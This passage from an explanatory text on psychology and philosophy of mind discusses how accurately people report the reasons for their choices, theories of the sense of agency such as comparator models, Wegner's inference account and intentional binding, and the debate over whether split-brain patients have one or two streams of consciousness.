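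The researchers then used the participants' choices to work out which features had mattered to them. In the standard model, a person gives each feature a weight, multiplies it by the option's score on that feature, adds up the results and picks the option with the higher total. If someone keeps choosing larger homes with worse kitchens, the model will give size a high weight and the kitchen a low one. Many people use shortcuts, such as going by a single feature, so the researchers also fitted models of those. Only 40 per cent of participants used the full method, though earlier studies had assumed everyone did.

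Reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two experiments with homes, and at 0.57 in the one with movies. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when such people were excluded. Participants found it harder to say which method they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified it entirely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

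Outsiders then saw all of another participant's choices and tried to report that person's weights. They did worse than the choosers, even though they earned money for accuracy and the choosers had not. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the outsiders' reports did for homes, and five times as much for movies. Outsiders who resembled the chooser in age, background and similar traits did no better than other outsiders, so the choosers' advantage probably didn't come from knowing how people like them usually choose.

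This result is strong evidence against the idea that people explain their choices only as an informed outsider would. Morris and colleagues think that direct introspection is a plausible source of the choosers' advantage. But the advantage may come from memory instead. Someone who decides at the start to ignore everything but size can later report that rule by remembering it, as they would any other plan. Carruthers can also explain the result, because the choosers had inner speech and images that the outsiders lacked. Researchers could test his explanation by having people repeat nonsense syllables aloud while choosing, which interferes with inner speech. If their reports then became only as accurate as an outsider's, that would support his explanation.

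The conditions also favoured accuracy. The experimenters listed the features that could matter and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to be accurate about factors that are obvious and plausible. The experimenters didn't ask about influences such as whether an option appeared on the left or the right. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured explained the differences.

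### Asking better questions

People may know more about their choices than they say when simply asked why. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for them to reach both at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. They usually said the idea had just dawned on them, but after persistent questioning almost a third mentioned the swinging cord.

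More questioning does not guarantee more accurate answers. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, a swinging cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. In later experiments on learning, people used certain kinds of words more often when an experimenter responded to those words with "good". Early researchers thought the learners were unaware of this influence, but others found that with thorough questioning every person who had learned could report it. Many writers objected that the questions themselves might have given people the idea. Nisbett and Wilson were not surprised that people could report the influence, because the experimenter's "good" was a highly plausible cause and almost the only thing that happened in the session.

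A less leading method is to help people relive a choice and describe it in detail without suggesting any content. When Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues used this method in a repeat of the face experiment, published in 2013 as *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, people detected 80 per cent of the switches. Describing a choice in such detail should also strengthen the memory of it, which may explain part of the result. The result still counts against the view that the original choice leaves nothing behind that a person could report.

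### How far the generalisation holds

The modest claim that people with intact brains sometimes explain their actions in the same way is well supported. They give plausible but wrong reasons when something influences them that doesn't seem like a possible reason, such as the position of stockings on a table or a word they learned a few minutes earlier. They also sometimes justify choices they never made, mostly quick choices between unfamiliar things that don't matter to them.

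The strong version is much less accurate when people pay attention and compare options on features they can name. In these cases, they report what mattered to them better than outsiders who have seen every choice they made. Many important decisions, such as renting a home, are more like this than like pointing at the prettier of two strangers. But a decision can involve both influences people can report and influences they can't. A tenant may be right that she cared most about size and still not know that seeing a flat last made her favour it.

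Errors alone, however many there are, cannot establish the strong version, that correct explanations are also inferences. A person can misremember one party and still remember most others because they attended them. Researchers would have to study the correct explanations, and the comparison with outsiders is the best method anyone has found for this.

People sometimes state their reasons before they act. Someone might tell a friend "I'm only looking at places near the station" and then rent a flat there. If that plan guided her choice, she correctly reports what the choice depended on when she repeats it afterwards. She can be right that she chose the flat, and about why, without knowing where in her brain the decision was made, and even if it wasn't made in any single place.

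## What makes an action feel like one's own?

People usually explain their actions only when asked, but the feeling that an action is theirs comes unprompted, normally while they are still moving. Psychologists call this feeling of causing an action the sense of agency. They distinguish it from the sense of ownership, the feeling that the moving body is one's own. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient still feels that the arm is hers, but not that she raised it.

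One theory is that the sense of agency comes from the processes that control movement. The main rival theory is that the feeling is an inference, like the explanations people give for their choices. Researchers have tested both theories mostly on people with intact brains, but both make predictions about split-brain patients.

### Comparing a prediction with a sensation

The first theory, the comparator model, grew out of a puzzle about vision. When the eyes move, the image shifts across the retina, yet the room seems to stay still. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict this shift and cancel it out. If you gently push the side of your eye with a finger, the brain sends no such command, and the room appears to jump.

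The model applies this idea to the whole body. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup. Her brain sends a motor command to her arm muscles and a copy of it to an internal model, a process that has learned what such commands usually do. The internal model predicts how the reach will look and feel. As her arm moves, her eyes, skin and joints send back the actual sensation, and her brain subtracts the prediction from it. If almost nothing is left over, she feels that she moved her arm. If somebody knocks her elbow, a lot is left over, and her sense of agency weakens.

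If u is the command, f(u) the predicted sensation and s the actual one, the mismatch is s − f(u). If the model predicts a reach of 30 centimetres and her hand travels 31, the mismatch is one centimetre. If a shove carries her hand 45 centimetres instead, the mismatch is 15.

The model also fits the fact that people feel a touch less strongly when they cause it themselves, which is why it is hard to tickle yourself. But it has trouble explaining how a comparison that finds no mismatch could produce a positive feeling of having done something. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018) argue in *Sense of Agency for Movements* that the comparison may be unnecessary, because a simpler model based on the motor signal alone explains the feeling of having moved equally well. They also point out that the feeling of moving one's finger is different from the feeling of causing something in the outside world,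 and that the standard experiments study only the second.

What the model implies for a split-brain patient depends on where the copy of the command goes. If the right hemisphere starts a movement of the left hand and the copy stays on that side, the speaking hemisphere receives the sensation of a moving hand without a prediction to subtract from it. The movement should then feel as it does when a doctor lifts the arm. Sperry's patients might have had this experience when they wondered aloud why they had just done something. P.S. showed no such surprise when his left hand chose the shovel. However, researchers often place the internal model in the cerebellum, which the surgery leaves intact, so some of the prediction may still reach both hemispheres.

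### Inferring it from one's own thoughts

In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) proposed that people infer their agency from what they were thinking just before they acted. They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day, thinking that a certain branch is about to move, and then seeing it move. If this happened again, the reader would probably feel that they were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people are in the same position with their own limbs, in that they think about a movement, the movement follows, and they take the thought to be the cause.

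In Wegner's theory, an action feels like one's own when a thought comes shortly before it (priority), the thought matches it (consistency), and it has no other obvious cause (exclusivity). For example, if a tree branch moves just as you think of it moving, you may feel that you moved it. The feeling disappears if the branch moves before you think of it, something else moves instead, or you notice a lumberjack pushing the tree. Nahmias (2005) describes how Wegner based the theory on David Hume's account of how people perceive causes. Wegner and Wheatley add that unconscious processes might produce both the thought and the action, so the feeling does not prove that the thought caused the action.

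Wegner and Wheatley tested priority with a set-up inspired by the Ouija board. A student and an assistant posing as another student rested their fingers on a small board fixed to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty toys, stopping it about every 30 seconds. After each stop, the student rated how much they had intended it, from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). The student also heard words through headphones. On four trials, the assistant secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan, and the student heard the toy's name 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after.

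The students rated these forced stops at 52 on average, close to the 56 they gave to stops they were free to make. Their ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came much earlier or just after it, as the theory predicts.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The confederate could not always force the stop, so at each interval only 27 to 40 of the 51 students gave a usable rating, and only eight gave all four. The analysis assumed that ratings were missing at random, but a stop was hard to force when the cursor was far from the toy, and the cursor's position could depend on where the student was trying to steer. A student could also have chosen the lowest rating, "I allowed the stop to happen", for a stop they went along with. Critics add that the students had their fingers on a moving board and may have felt their hands contributing to a joint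 movement without feeling that a thought had caused it.

People also sometimes attribute their own actions to others. Wegner and Fuller asked students to sense the tiny finger movements of a confederate whose fingers touched theirs on two answer keys, and to press "yes" or "no" on the confederate's behalf. The students heard easy questions and answered 87 per cent of them correctly. They gave the confederate 37 per cent of the credit for the answers, although the confederate had heard none of the questions.

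### Someone else's arms

In the next experiment, the student's hands took no part in the action. Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004), in *Vicarious Agency*, had students stand in front of a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock. A helper stood behind each student and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's gloved arms appeared where the student's should have been. The helper then followed 26 instructions heard through headphones, such as waving with the right hand.

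Sixteen students heard the same instructions and 17 heard nothing. Those who heard the instructions rated their feeling of controlling the arms at 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for the others. The two groups did not reliably differ in how much the arms felt like their own, so the instructions increased the sense of agency without clearly changing the sense of ownership.

In a second experiment, with 137 students, those who heard the wrong instructions reported feeling about as much control (1.77) as those who heard none (1.74), while those who heard the right ones reported more (2.46). The helper also snapped a rubber band against their own wrist before and after the session, while a sensor on the student's fingers measured changes in sweating. Everybody reacted to the first snap, but only the students who had heard the right instructions reacted as strongly to the second.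 This reaction is hard to fake, but it had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much control a student reported, so it may have measured something else, such as sympathy for the helper.

A third experiment, with 123 students, varied the timing of the instructions and what the students did with their own hidden hands:

| What the student heard and did | Feeling of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Heard nothing | 1.82 |
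| Heard each instruction 3 seconds after the helper | 1.71 |
| Heard it at the same time as the helper | 2.02 |
| Heard it 3 seconds before the helper | 2.55 |
| Heard it at the same time and made a small version of the movement | 2.87 |
| Heard it at the same time and tapped their legs instead | 2.32 |

Wegner and colleagues combined the last four groups, which averaged 2.47, and found a statistically reliable difference from the first two, which averaged 1.76. However, the third group, which repeated the main condition of the earlier experiments, averaged only 0.2 points above the students who heard nothing. In all three experiments, no group's average reached the middle of the scale. The students felt slightly more control over the arms than they otherwise would have, but they did not think they were controlling them.

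*Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* reports that many later studies have reproduced the general finding with other tasks, including stopping a moving square on a screen and seeming to cause other people's eye movements. Most of these studies tested the same idea in a new way, so they do not show how reliable the original result is. Repeats of the mirror experiment have been small. *Ageing and agency* used 14 younger and 14 older adults, and mentions an earlier study with only eight participants.

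### Narrators and comparators

In their 2007 paper *Narrators and Comparators*, the philosophers Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie argue that the two theories explain different things. On a narrator theory, people recognise their actions by fitting them into a story about themselves, and Gazzaniga's interpreter is an obvious candidate for the source of that story. Bayne and Pacherie think such a story helps to explain people's judgements about what they have done but not their experience of acting, which they trace to comparators in the machinery that produces the movement.

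They compare this with vision. People usually judge that there is a cup on the table because they see one, although other beliefs can override what they see. In the same way, a person's experience of acting normally leads her to judge that she acted, and she relies on the story when that experience is missing or hard to believe.

On this view, the experiments with the Ouija-like board and the mirror show less than Wegner thought, because both measure agency by asking for a rating afterwards, which is a judgement. *Beyond the “urge to move”* warns of a related problem with patients, that explicit questions can distort the feeling they are meant to measure. Wegner could reply that an inference can change how something feels. The students' reactions to the rubber band give him some support, but it is limited because those reactions were only weakly linked to the ratings.

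The division between experience and judgement may also apply to the split-brain cases. The man who stood up on command might have lacked the usual experience of getting up on purpose and still judged that he had done so, because nobody else was moving his legs. His answer about wanting a drink is evidence of his judgement, but nobody asked him about the experience.

### Weighing several cues at once

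Other theories combine the two kinds of evidence. In one widely discussed account, the brain first weighs several cues, including the match between prediction and sensation, according to how reliable each one is. This produces a feeling of agency, which beliefs and context then turn into a judgement.

Wegner and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why the weights matter. Patients with apraxia, who have lost the ability to make skilled movements, tried to make gestures such as crossing the middle finger over the index finger. They watched a video of either their own hand or the experimenter's and had to say which it was. When the hand on the screen made the requested gesture, they often said it was theirs, even though they usually could not make the gesture themselves. The sensations from their own clumsy fingers apparently counted for less than the intended gesture and the sight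 of a hand making it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how such weighing could work. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a woman starts out 90 per cent confident that she caused a movement. If she did cause it, the chance of a mismatch between prediction and sensation is 0.1. If she did not, it is 0.6. She then notices a mismatch. The probability that she acted is

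(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.15 = 0.6

so she should still think it more likely than not that she acted. If she had started at 50 per cent, the same mismatch would leave

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.14

and she should conclude that she probably did not act. Wegner's cues fit into the starting figure. It will be high if she had just been thinking of the movement and nobody else was near. A split-brain patient alone with his own left hand has every reason to start very high, which may be why one unexpected movement rarely makes him disown it.

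### Does intentional binding measure agency?

Ratings can reflect what people think they ought to say, so researchers wanted an indirect measure. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and his colleagues asked people to press a key while watching a rotating clock hand. A tone followed each press by 250 milliseconds. Participants reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. They placed the press slightly later than when no tone followed it, and the tone slightly earlier than when no press came before it, so the gap between them seemed shorter than it was. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch involuntarily, the gap seemed longer.

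Haggard's team called the shortening intentional binding, and many researchers have since used it to measure the sense of agency without asking participants about it. *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding* recommends it as an objective and repeatable alternative to verbal reports.

Intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its outcome, may depend on cause and effect in general rather than on intention. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* mentions that the shortening disappeared when experimenters led people to believe that the two events had no causal connection. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, a virtual-reality experiment that matched what people saw and felt found binding of the same size whether or not they acted intentionally. *Intentional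 Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* also found no sign that the effect depends on predictions from the motor system, which the comparator model relies on.

The involuntary twitches seem to favour Haggard's interpretation, but *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers another explanation. To use illustrative figures, suppose people expect an action and its effect to be about 200 milliseconds apart, and their estimates shift towards that figure. If they sense a deliberate press 10 milliseconds late, the sensed gap before the tone is 240 milliseconds, and it shrinks towards 200. If they sense a twitch 80 milliseconds late, the sensed gap is 170 milliseconds, and it stretches. The same belief about cause and effect would then explain both results without any role for intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* also says that the stretching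 is easier to explain by causal inference, and that intention's effect on binding, when there is one, is rather small.

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies, still treats binding as a reliable measure of agency. It reports a modest shift in the perceived time of the action, which was larger when the action was more voluntary. The shift in the perceived time of the outcome was large, and its size depended on how voluntary the action was, which sense detected the outcome, whether it was pleasant, and how long it took to arrive.

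These results are compatible if intention adds to a binding effect that would exist without it. Binding would then be a poor measure of how much agency a person feels, although comparing the same person's voluntary and passive movements under carefully matched conditions could still be informative.

### When the hands disagree

One of van Wagenen's first patients sometimes found herself opening a door with her right hand while her left tried to push it shut, or putting on a dress with one hand and pulling it off with the other. She blamed "the muscles of my left side". Marinsek and Gazzaniga, who quote her, say that in such cases the illusion of control breaks down but the illusion of unity holds. She no longer claims to control her left hand, but she doesn't attribute its movements to anyone else.

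Calling the feeling of unity an illusion assumes that the patient is really divided, which remains in dispute. The pattern in her report does not depend on that, and the Bayesian example suggests one reason for it. "I did not do it" covers two possibilities, that her hand moved without her control and that another agent moved it. Suppose she starts by giving these probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and a mismatch is equally likely under both:

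| Explanation | Before | After one mismatch | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| I did it | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| My hand moved without my control | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Another agent moved it | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Two mismatches are enough for the patient to stop claiming control of her hand, but she still considers a second agent unlikely, as most people would with a leg cramp. But she would reach the same conclusion if her right hemisphere did contain a second agent, because her only evidence of it would be a hand that moved against her intentions. Her report is therefore good evidence of how she experiences the conflict but weak evidence of its cause.

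Doctors call similar behaviour alien hand when it occurs after strokes and other brain damage, as well as after surgery. *Good Prognosis of Mixed Alien Hand Syndrome by Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercise* distinguishes a frontal form, in which the hand gropes for objects and has trouble letting go, a callosal form, in which the hands conflict, and a posterior form. The original French term described patients who did not recognise their left hand as their own when it was out of sight, a failure of ownership. Bogen widened the term to cover any hand that a patient finds foreign or uncooperative. Some researchers therefore prefer "anarchic hand" for a hand that acts against its owner's wishes but still feels like part of the body, a failure of agency alone.

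Some patients with an alien hand come closer to describing a second agent. Wegner and Wheatley cite a woman whose left hand grabbed nearby objects, pulled at her clothes and took hold of her throat while she slept, so she went to bed with the arm tied. She never denied that the hand was hers, but she spoke of it as if it acted by itself. *A New Sign of Callosal Disconnection Syndrome* (Lavados, Carrasco and colleagues, 2002) describes a woman whose hands came into conflict after a bleed in the corpus callosum. According to the abstract, she also occasionally felt a second left hand, and when told to move one hand she sometimes automatically made the movement with the other. But feeling an extra hand is a disturbance of the sense of the body, and she could feel one without feeling that someone else was using it.

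Researchers disagree about what drives an alien hand. *Alien Hand, Restless Brain* describes one family of explanations in which objects in view trigger movements by reflex, and the brain fails to suppress them because of damage to the areas that normally do so or to the fibres that carry their signals between the hemispheres. On these accounts, nobody decided to make the movement. Another explanation is that the movement is purposeful, but the intention behind it exists in one hemisphere and cannot reach the other. The sight of a door handle or a sleeve could trigger a pull, so reflex explains the most famous conflicts quite well. To support the second explanation, researchers would need to see a hand keep pursuing a goal that nothing in view suggested.

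Hand conflicts are hard to study because they may not occur during testing. *Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis* describes a patient, DA, whose hands clashed at home but performed correctly whenever researchers tested them. *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* describes another patient, MS, who would open a wardrobe with one hand only for the other to shut it. When researchers tested her two and a half years after her stroke, the conflicts had mostly stopped, though they occasionally came back under stress.

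### Two desires, one person

A few patients report conflicting intentions rather than just a disobedient hand. *Conflict of intentions due to callosal disconnection* (Nishikawa et al., 2001) describes three people with damage to the corpus callosum who could not carry out ordinary actions because a competing intention interfered.

The first patient was a 41-year-old construction worker who had had a stroke. At first his hands worked against each other. He would repeatedly open a sliding door with his right hand and close it with his left, until he called his wife. This faded within about two months, but by then a different problem had begun. He would stop on the stairs for 10 to 20 minutes because, he said, "a wish to descend came into my mind". A doctor once found him stepping back and forth in a corridor with a washbowl because he wanted both to take a bath and to go to the toilet. The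 second patient, a maintenance worker, got stuck at the top of a stepladder because he wanted both to climb down and not to. He could do what he had first intended if somebody encouraged him.

The third patient, a waitress recovering from brain surgery, once froze with a teacup in her hand until her mother moved it. She described an intention that vanished when she tried to act on it, not two desires. She also said she had been less upset while her right hand was moving by itself than after it calmed down.

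Nishikawa and colleagues found four similar cases in earlier reports, including two of the patients Akelaitis examined after van Wagenen's operations. One of these patients would start to get up from a chair and suddenly want to sit down again. The other became aware of wanting a jacket only after going out into the cold twice. His case fits Wegner's theory well, since he seems to have discovered his intention from what he was doing.

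In all seven patients the damage included at least half of the body of the corpus callosum, the long middle section, but only one had a complete cut. Nishikawa and colleagues suggest that the remaining fibres may let a tendency that arises in the right hemisphere reach the left, so that the patient can feel it as a desire and talk about it. Otherwise, the patient would see only a hand doing something odd. There is too little evidence to test this explanation. The three new patients all had low scores on intelligence tests, and their doctors relied on what the patients said about their own experiences. Nishikawa and colleagues admit that, without a brain scan and other tests, the behaviour could be mistaken for a psychiatric symptom or even normal indecision.

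Still, each of the two men reported two conflicting intentions, and neither thought that one of them belonged to somebody else. None of the three had delusions or the feeling, known from schizophrenia, that an outside force was controlling them. They experienced the conflict as difficulty making up their own minds. The sense that an intention is mine can therefore survive when a person can no longer settle on one, although the two usually go together.

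### A measurement nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have measured the sense of agency directly in split-brain patients, through either ratings or intentional binding. The evidence comes from remarks made during other experiments and from patients' accounts of daily life. Bekir and colleagues' recent tests of the German patients did not cover agency.

Existing methods could test the comparator model and Wegner's theory in split-brain patients. The experimenter would flash the word "press" to the right hemisphere, prompting the patient to press a key with the left hand, and then ask the patient to say how much control they had felt. On other trials, a motor would move the same finger. If the speaking hemisphere has no access to the motor command or any prediction based on it, the comparator model implies that the patient should rate the two movements about the same. Wegner's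 theory implies that the ratings should rise if the speaking hemisphere receives the word "press" about a second before the finger moves, even when the motor moves it.

The experimenter could measure binding on the same trials by showing the whole clock in the right half-field, where the speaking hemisphere could read it. For patients whose right hemisphere cannot read "press", a picture of a finger on a key might work instead.

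## Is a split-brain patient one person or two?

The patients who felt two conflicting wishes took both to be their own, but a thinker who unknowingly shared a body with another might feel much the same.

People debated this question before surgeons began cutting the corpus callosum for medical reasons, and the debate continued afterward. In 1860, the German psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that the cut would make two selves out of one, as a worm cut in half becomes two worms. William McDougall, a British psychologist who believed in something like a soul, expected the opposite. Schechter recounts that McDougall asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if McDougall ever developed an incurable disease, and that nobody took up the offer.

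The question is hard partly because people may be counting different things, and the counts need not agree. They may be counting streams of consciousness (sets of experiences that a subject has together), agents (which act on their own beliefs and aims), or persons (who can also think of themselves as one among others and answer to them).

### Nagel's doubt

In 1971, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote the first philosophical article devoted to these patients, "Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness". He went through the possible answers and found something wrong with each.

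What patients do with the left hand seems to take too much understanding for the right hemisphere to be a mindless automaton. Outside the laboratory, though, patients act too much like people with one mind, which counts against their having two. Nagel could not make sense of a single mind with disconnected contents either, because the contents on each side are so well connected to each other and so badly connected to those on the other side. If patients had one mind at home and two during experiments, sitting down in front of a screen would have to create a mind, even though nothing in the anatomy of the brain changes at that moment.

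Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits these patients. In a passage that Lövgren quotes, he blamed the ordinary idea of "a single subject of experience and action". Most brains are integrated well enough for the idea to work, so people with intact brains have no reason to doubt it.

Later evidence also counted against the view that the right hemisphere is an automaton. Sperry, Zaidel and Zaidel (1979), in *Self recognition and social awareness in the deconnected minor hemisphere*, fitted two commissurotomy patients with a contact lens that blocked half of the view and moved with the eye. This let the patients study arrays of four to nine pictures at length while only one hemisphere received them. The arrays mixed pictures of strangers with photographs of the patients themselves, their relatives, pets and belongings, and well-known public figures. When only the right hemisphere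 received the pictures, the patients picked out the familiar ones and showed appropriate emotions, at a level roughly comparable to the left. They seemed to recognise their own faces and families, rather than just matching shapes as an automaton might.

Philosophers and psychologists have since defended nearly every answer that Nagel rejected. Their positions differ in what they imply about the KEY/RING trial:

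| Position | What happens when KEY appears on the left and RING on the right |
|---|---|
| Two streams | One stream of consciousness includes KEY and a separate one includes RING |
| Switching | There is one stream, which never includes both words at once |
| One agent, unintegrated perception | One agent perceives both words but cannot combine them |
| Partial unity | Nobody experiences the words together, but each may be experienced together with some third thing, such as a mood |

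### The case for two streams, and Bayne's attack on it

In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, Tim Bayne sets out the case that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, then argues against it. He counts someone's consciousness as unified at a given moment if there is something it is like for them to have all their experiences together. For example, a man who drinks a macchiato while a word is on the tip of his tongue experiences the taste and the feeling of searching for the word as parts of one larger experience.

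The argument that a split-brain patient lacks this unity goes as follows:

1. She experiences KEY, and she experiences RING.
2. She has no experience of KEY and RING together.
3. If the two experiences were unified, she would have an experience of both together.
4. So the two experiences are not unified.

Step 2 does not depend on her failure to read the compound word, since a person could see two words without joining them. But she gives no sign, by voice or with either hand, that she saw two words. Bayne finds the argument highly plausible if she has both experiences at the same time, an assumption he goes on to question.

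The patient's behaviour is another argument for two streams of consciousness. She can say "ring" but not "key", and her left hand can pick out a key but not a ring. If one stream contained both words, she should be able to say either word and pick out either object with that hand. Bayne thinks this kind of evidence is a good guide but not proof. Three-year-olds who are told to switch from sorting cards by colour to sorting them by animal usually keep sorting by colour, even though they answer questions about the new rule correctly. They seem to be conscious of a rule that guides their speech but not their hands, yet nobody concludes that they have two streams of consciousness.

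Bayne's main objection to two streams is that patients are too well integrated. Some patients who kept part of the corpus callosum can compare objects felt with the two hands, but not shapes seen on the two sides. They can also compare what each hand feels with what they see on the same side. So their experience of touch seems to belong with what they see on each side. If so, the two supposed streams overlap.

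A defender of two streams can answer that each stream contains its own copy of the touch experience. Bayne replies that philosophers usually identify an experience by who has it, when, and what it is an experience of, so one subject cannot have two identical experiences at once. This reply works only if the patient is one subject, which Bayne assumes throughout. If there are two subjects, each can have a copy, just as two people watching the same film can have matching experiences.

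Copies also help to explain the patients' ordinary behaviour. A patient who can move her eyes soon brings everything in the room to both hemispheres, so both streams would contain much the same scene. Bayne doubts that this is enough, because different thoughts, feelings and intentions in the two streams should still produce conflicts in the patient's behaviour. He has a point, though two streams that grew out of one set of memories and habits might differ less than he supposes. Some patients' hands did conflict.

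### One stream that switches

Bayne proposes that consciousness in a split-brain patient moves between the hemispheres, with only one supporting experience at any moment. On this view, the patient has a single, fully unified stream of consciousness. Lövgren quotes the version in Bayne's 2010 book, in which the patient may be conscious of "key" or of "ring" but never of both at once.

This model fits the composite-face results well. Which half of the face patients went by depended on the task, not on the hand they used, and a single stream would produce this pattern if the task determines which hemisphere is conscious. The model also explains why patients don't notice anything missing, since none of their experiences includes a gap.

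Lövgren objects that the patient in the KEY/RING trial meets the ordinary behavioural test for conscious perception of both words. She reports one of them in speech. To find the key by touch, she has to understand the other, work out what a key would feel like, and choose it from several objects. He contrasts this with blindsight, in which brain damage leaves people unaware of part of their view, although they can guess above chance what is there. A thirsty person with blindsight who has not been told that an object there is a glass of water does not reach for it, even after correctly guessing its position. The split-brain patient makes much more intelligent use of the word KEY.

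Bayne can't easily resist this objection, because he uses a similar argument himself. Since the right hemisphere handles tasks far more complex than those scientists attribute to unconscious processes, he rejects the idea that it is never conscious. Yet on his model, each hemisphere must be unconscious whenever the other is conscious, and in some experiments both work at the same time. J.W. held a separate sequence of positions in each hemisphere and remembered both. Perhaps he stored one of them unconsciously until he needed it. Experimenters would have to show that the hemispheres take turns, for instance by finding that a difficult conscious task in one always interrupts the other. The visual search results suggest that they need not take turns.

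Other philosophers have suggested that the number of minds changes, from one in daily life to two in the laboratory. Schechter objects, much as Nagel did, that the surgical cut is the same in both places. In a review of Schechter's book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith finds the idea less strange than it looks. If a mind is a pattern of activity, it could divide quickly when the activity does. But the hemispheres are physically separate in daily life too, so a single pattern would have to run partly through the body and surroundings they share. Some philosophers believe that a mind can extend beyond the brain in this way, but anyone who doesn't will have trouble accepting this version of the idea.

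### Pinto's single agent

Pinto explains his two patients' answers by proposing that each patient is a single agent whose streams of information from the two sides "remain unintegrated", as an article on OUPblog puts it.

Schechter and Bayne disagree about how many streams of consciousness split-brain patients have, but they wrote a joint reply, *Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (2021), which distinguishes two meanings of "unified consciousness". On an agency-based conception, consciousness is unified if the conscious states belong to a single agent. On an experience-based conception, it is unified if the subject has the experiences together.

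They then argue that it is an open question whether Pinto's patient DDC is even one agent. Three mechanisms could produce his answers, and the experiments did not establish which one did. If his left hand gave the correct answer because a facial twitch had passed it from one hemisphere to the other, two agents might have been cooperating. Whether he is one agent also depends on what it takes to be one agent, which more data cannot settle.

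Even if DDC is one agent, Schechter and Bayne find it hard to see how his experience could be fully unified. If he experienced both shapes in the matching test as parts of one scene, it is puzzling that he could not compare them. Pinto can reply that a person can have two things in view without being able to compare them. That is true of a crowded scene seen for an instant, but it is harder to believe of two simple shapes.

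Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. In their 2020 joint review, Pinto and his colleagues use "unified" to mean that all the experiences belong to one subject. DDC could be unified in that sense while lacking the single overall experience that Bayne has in mind, much as one person might own two unrelated diaries. If Pinto's experiments are evidence of any kind of unity, it is unity in DDC's control of his answers. Concluding from this that DDC is a single subject requires the further premise that one controller means one subject.

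### Partial unity

The philosopher Michael Lockwood proposed in 1989 that consciousness could be partly unified. On his view, if the patient experiences KEY, RING and anxiety, the anxiety could be unified with KEY and with RING even though KEY and RING are not unified with each other.

Whether partial unity is possible depends on what kind of relation "experienced together" is. Most people assume it is like being the same height. If Ann is the same height as Bob, and Bob is the same height as Carol, then Ann is the same height as Carol. Partial unity requires it to be like living next door, since Ann can live next door to Bob, and Bob next door to Carol, without Ann living next door to Carol.

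Bayne agrees that the raw data seem to favour partial unity over two streams, since patients show too much integration for two streams and too little for one. But he doubts whether partial unity is coherent, because he has great difficulty conceiving of a point of view that is only partly joined up. This differs from being unable to imagine being such a patient. Nobody can imagine being a bat either, but there may still be something it is like to be one, and Bayne can at least conceive of a bat having a point of view. He admits that others may not share his intuition about partial unity, or may think the evidence outweighs it.

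The best evidence for partial unity concerns moods. A distressing picture shown only to the right hemisphere seems to change the mood of the patient who speaks, even though the patient cannot say what it showed. The surgery leaves the deep structures involved in emotion connected, so both hemispheres might share a single mood. Godfrey-Smith reports Schechter's alternative, that the emotion may pass from one hemisphere to the other and produce a separate feeling in each. A racing heart would be enough to do this, because both hemispheres receive signals from the same heart. Godfrey-Smith finds the evidence unclear and complains that Schechter's book gives partial unity too little space, though she had earlier defended the idea as coherent.

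By 2021, Bayne had moved some way towards the idea. Schechter and Bayne conclude that consciousness in split-brain patients may be partially unified.

### What theories of consciousness predict

A well-supported general theory of consciousness could settle the question, because researchers could use its criteria for a conscious subject to count the subjects in a split brain. The three theories that researchers have applied to the question lead to conflicting answers.

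The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to phi, a measure of how far a system integrates its information. According to the theory, a conscious subject exists wherever a system has a higher phi than any system that overlaps it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that phi before surgery is 30 for the whole brain and 10 for each half. The whole has the highest value, so there is one subject. If surgery lowers phi for the whole to 6 and each half stays at 10, there are two. The theory also seems to imply that if a surgeon cut the fibres one at a time, the number of subjects would go from one to two at a single cut. BT, who kept about a centimetre of his corpus callosum, would then be either one subject or two.

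According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a central network, mainly in frontal areas. Each hemisphere has its own frontal areas, so each could broadcast separately. The theory therefore appears to imply that there are two subjects in a split-brain patient, though its supporters have not said much about split brains.

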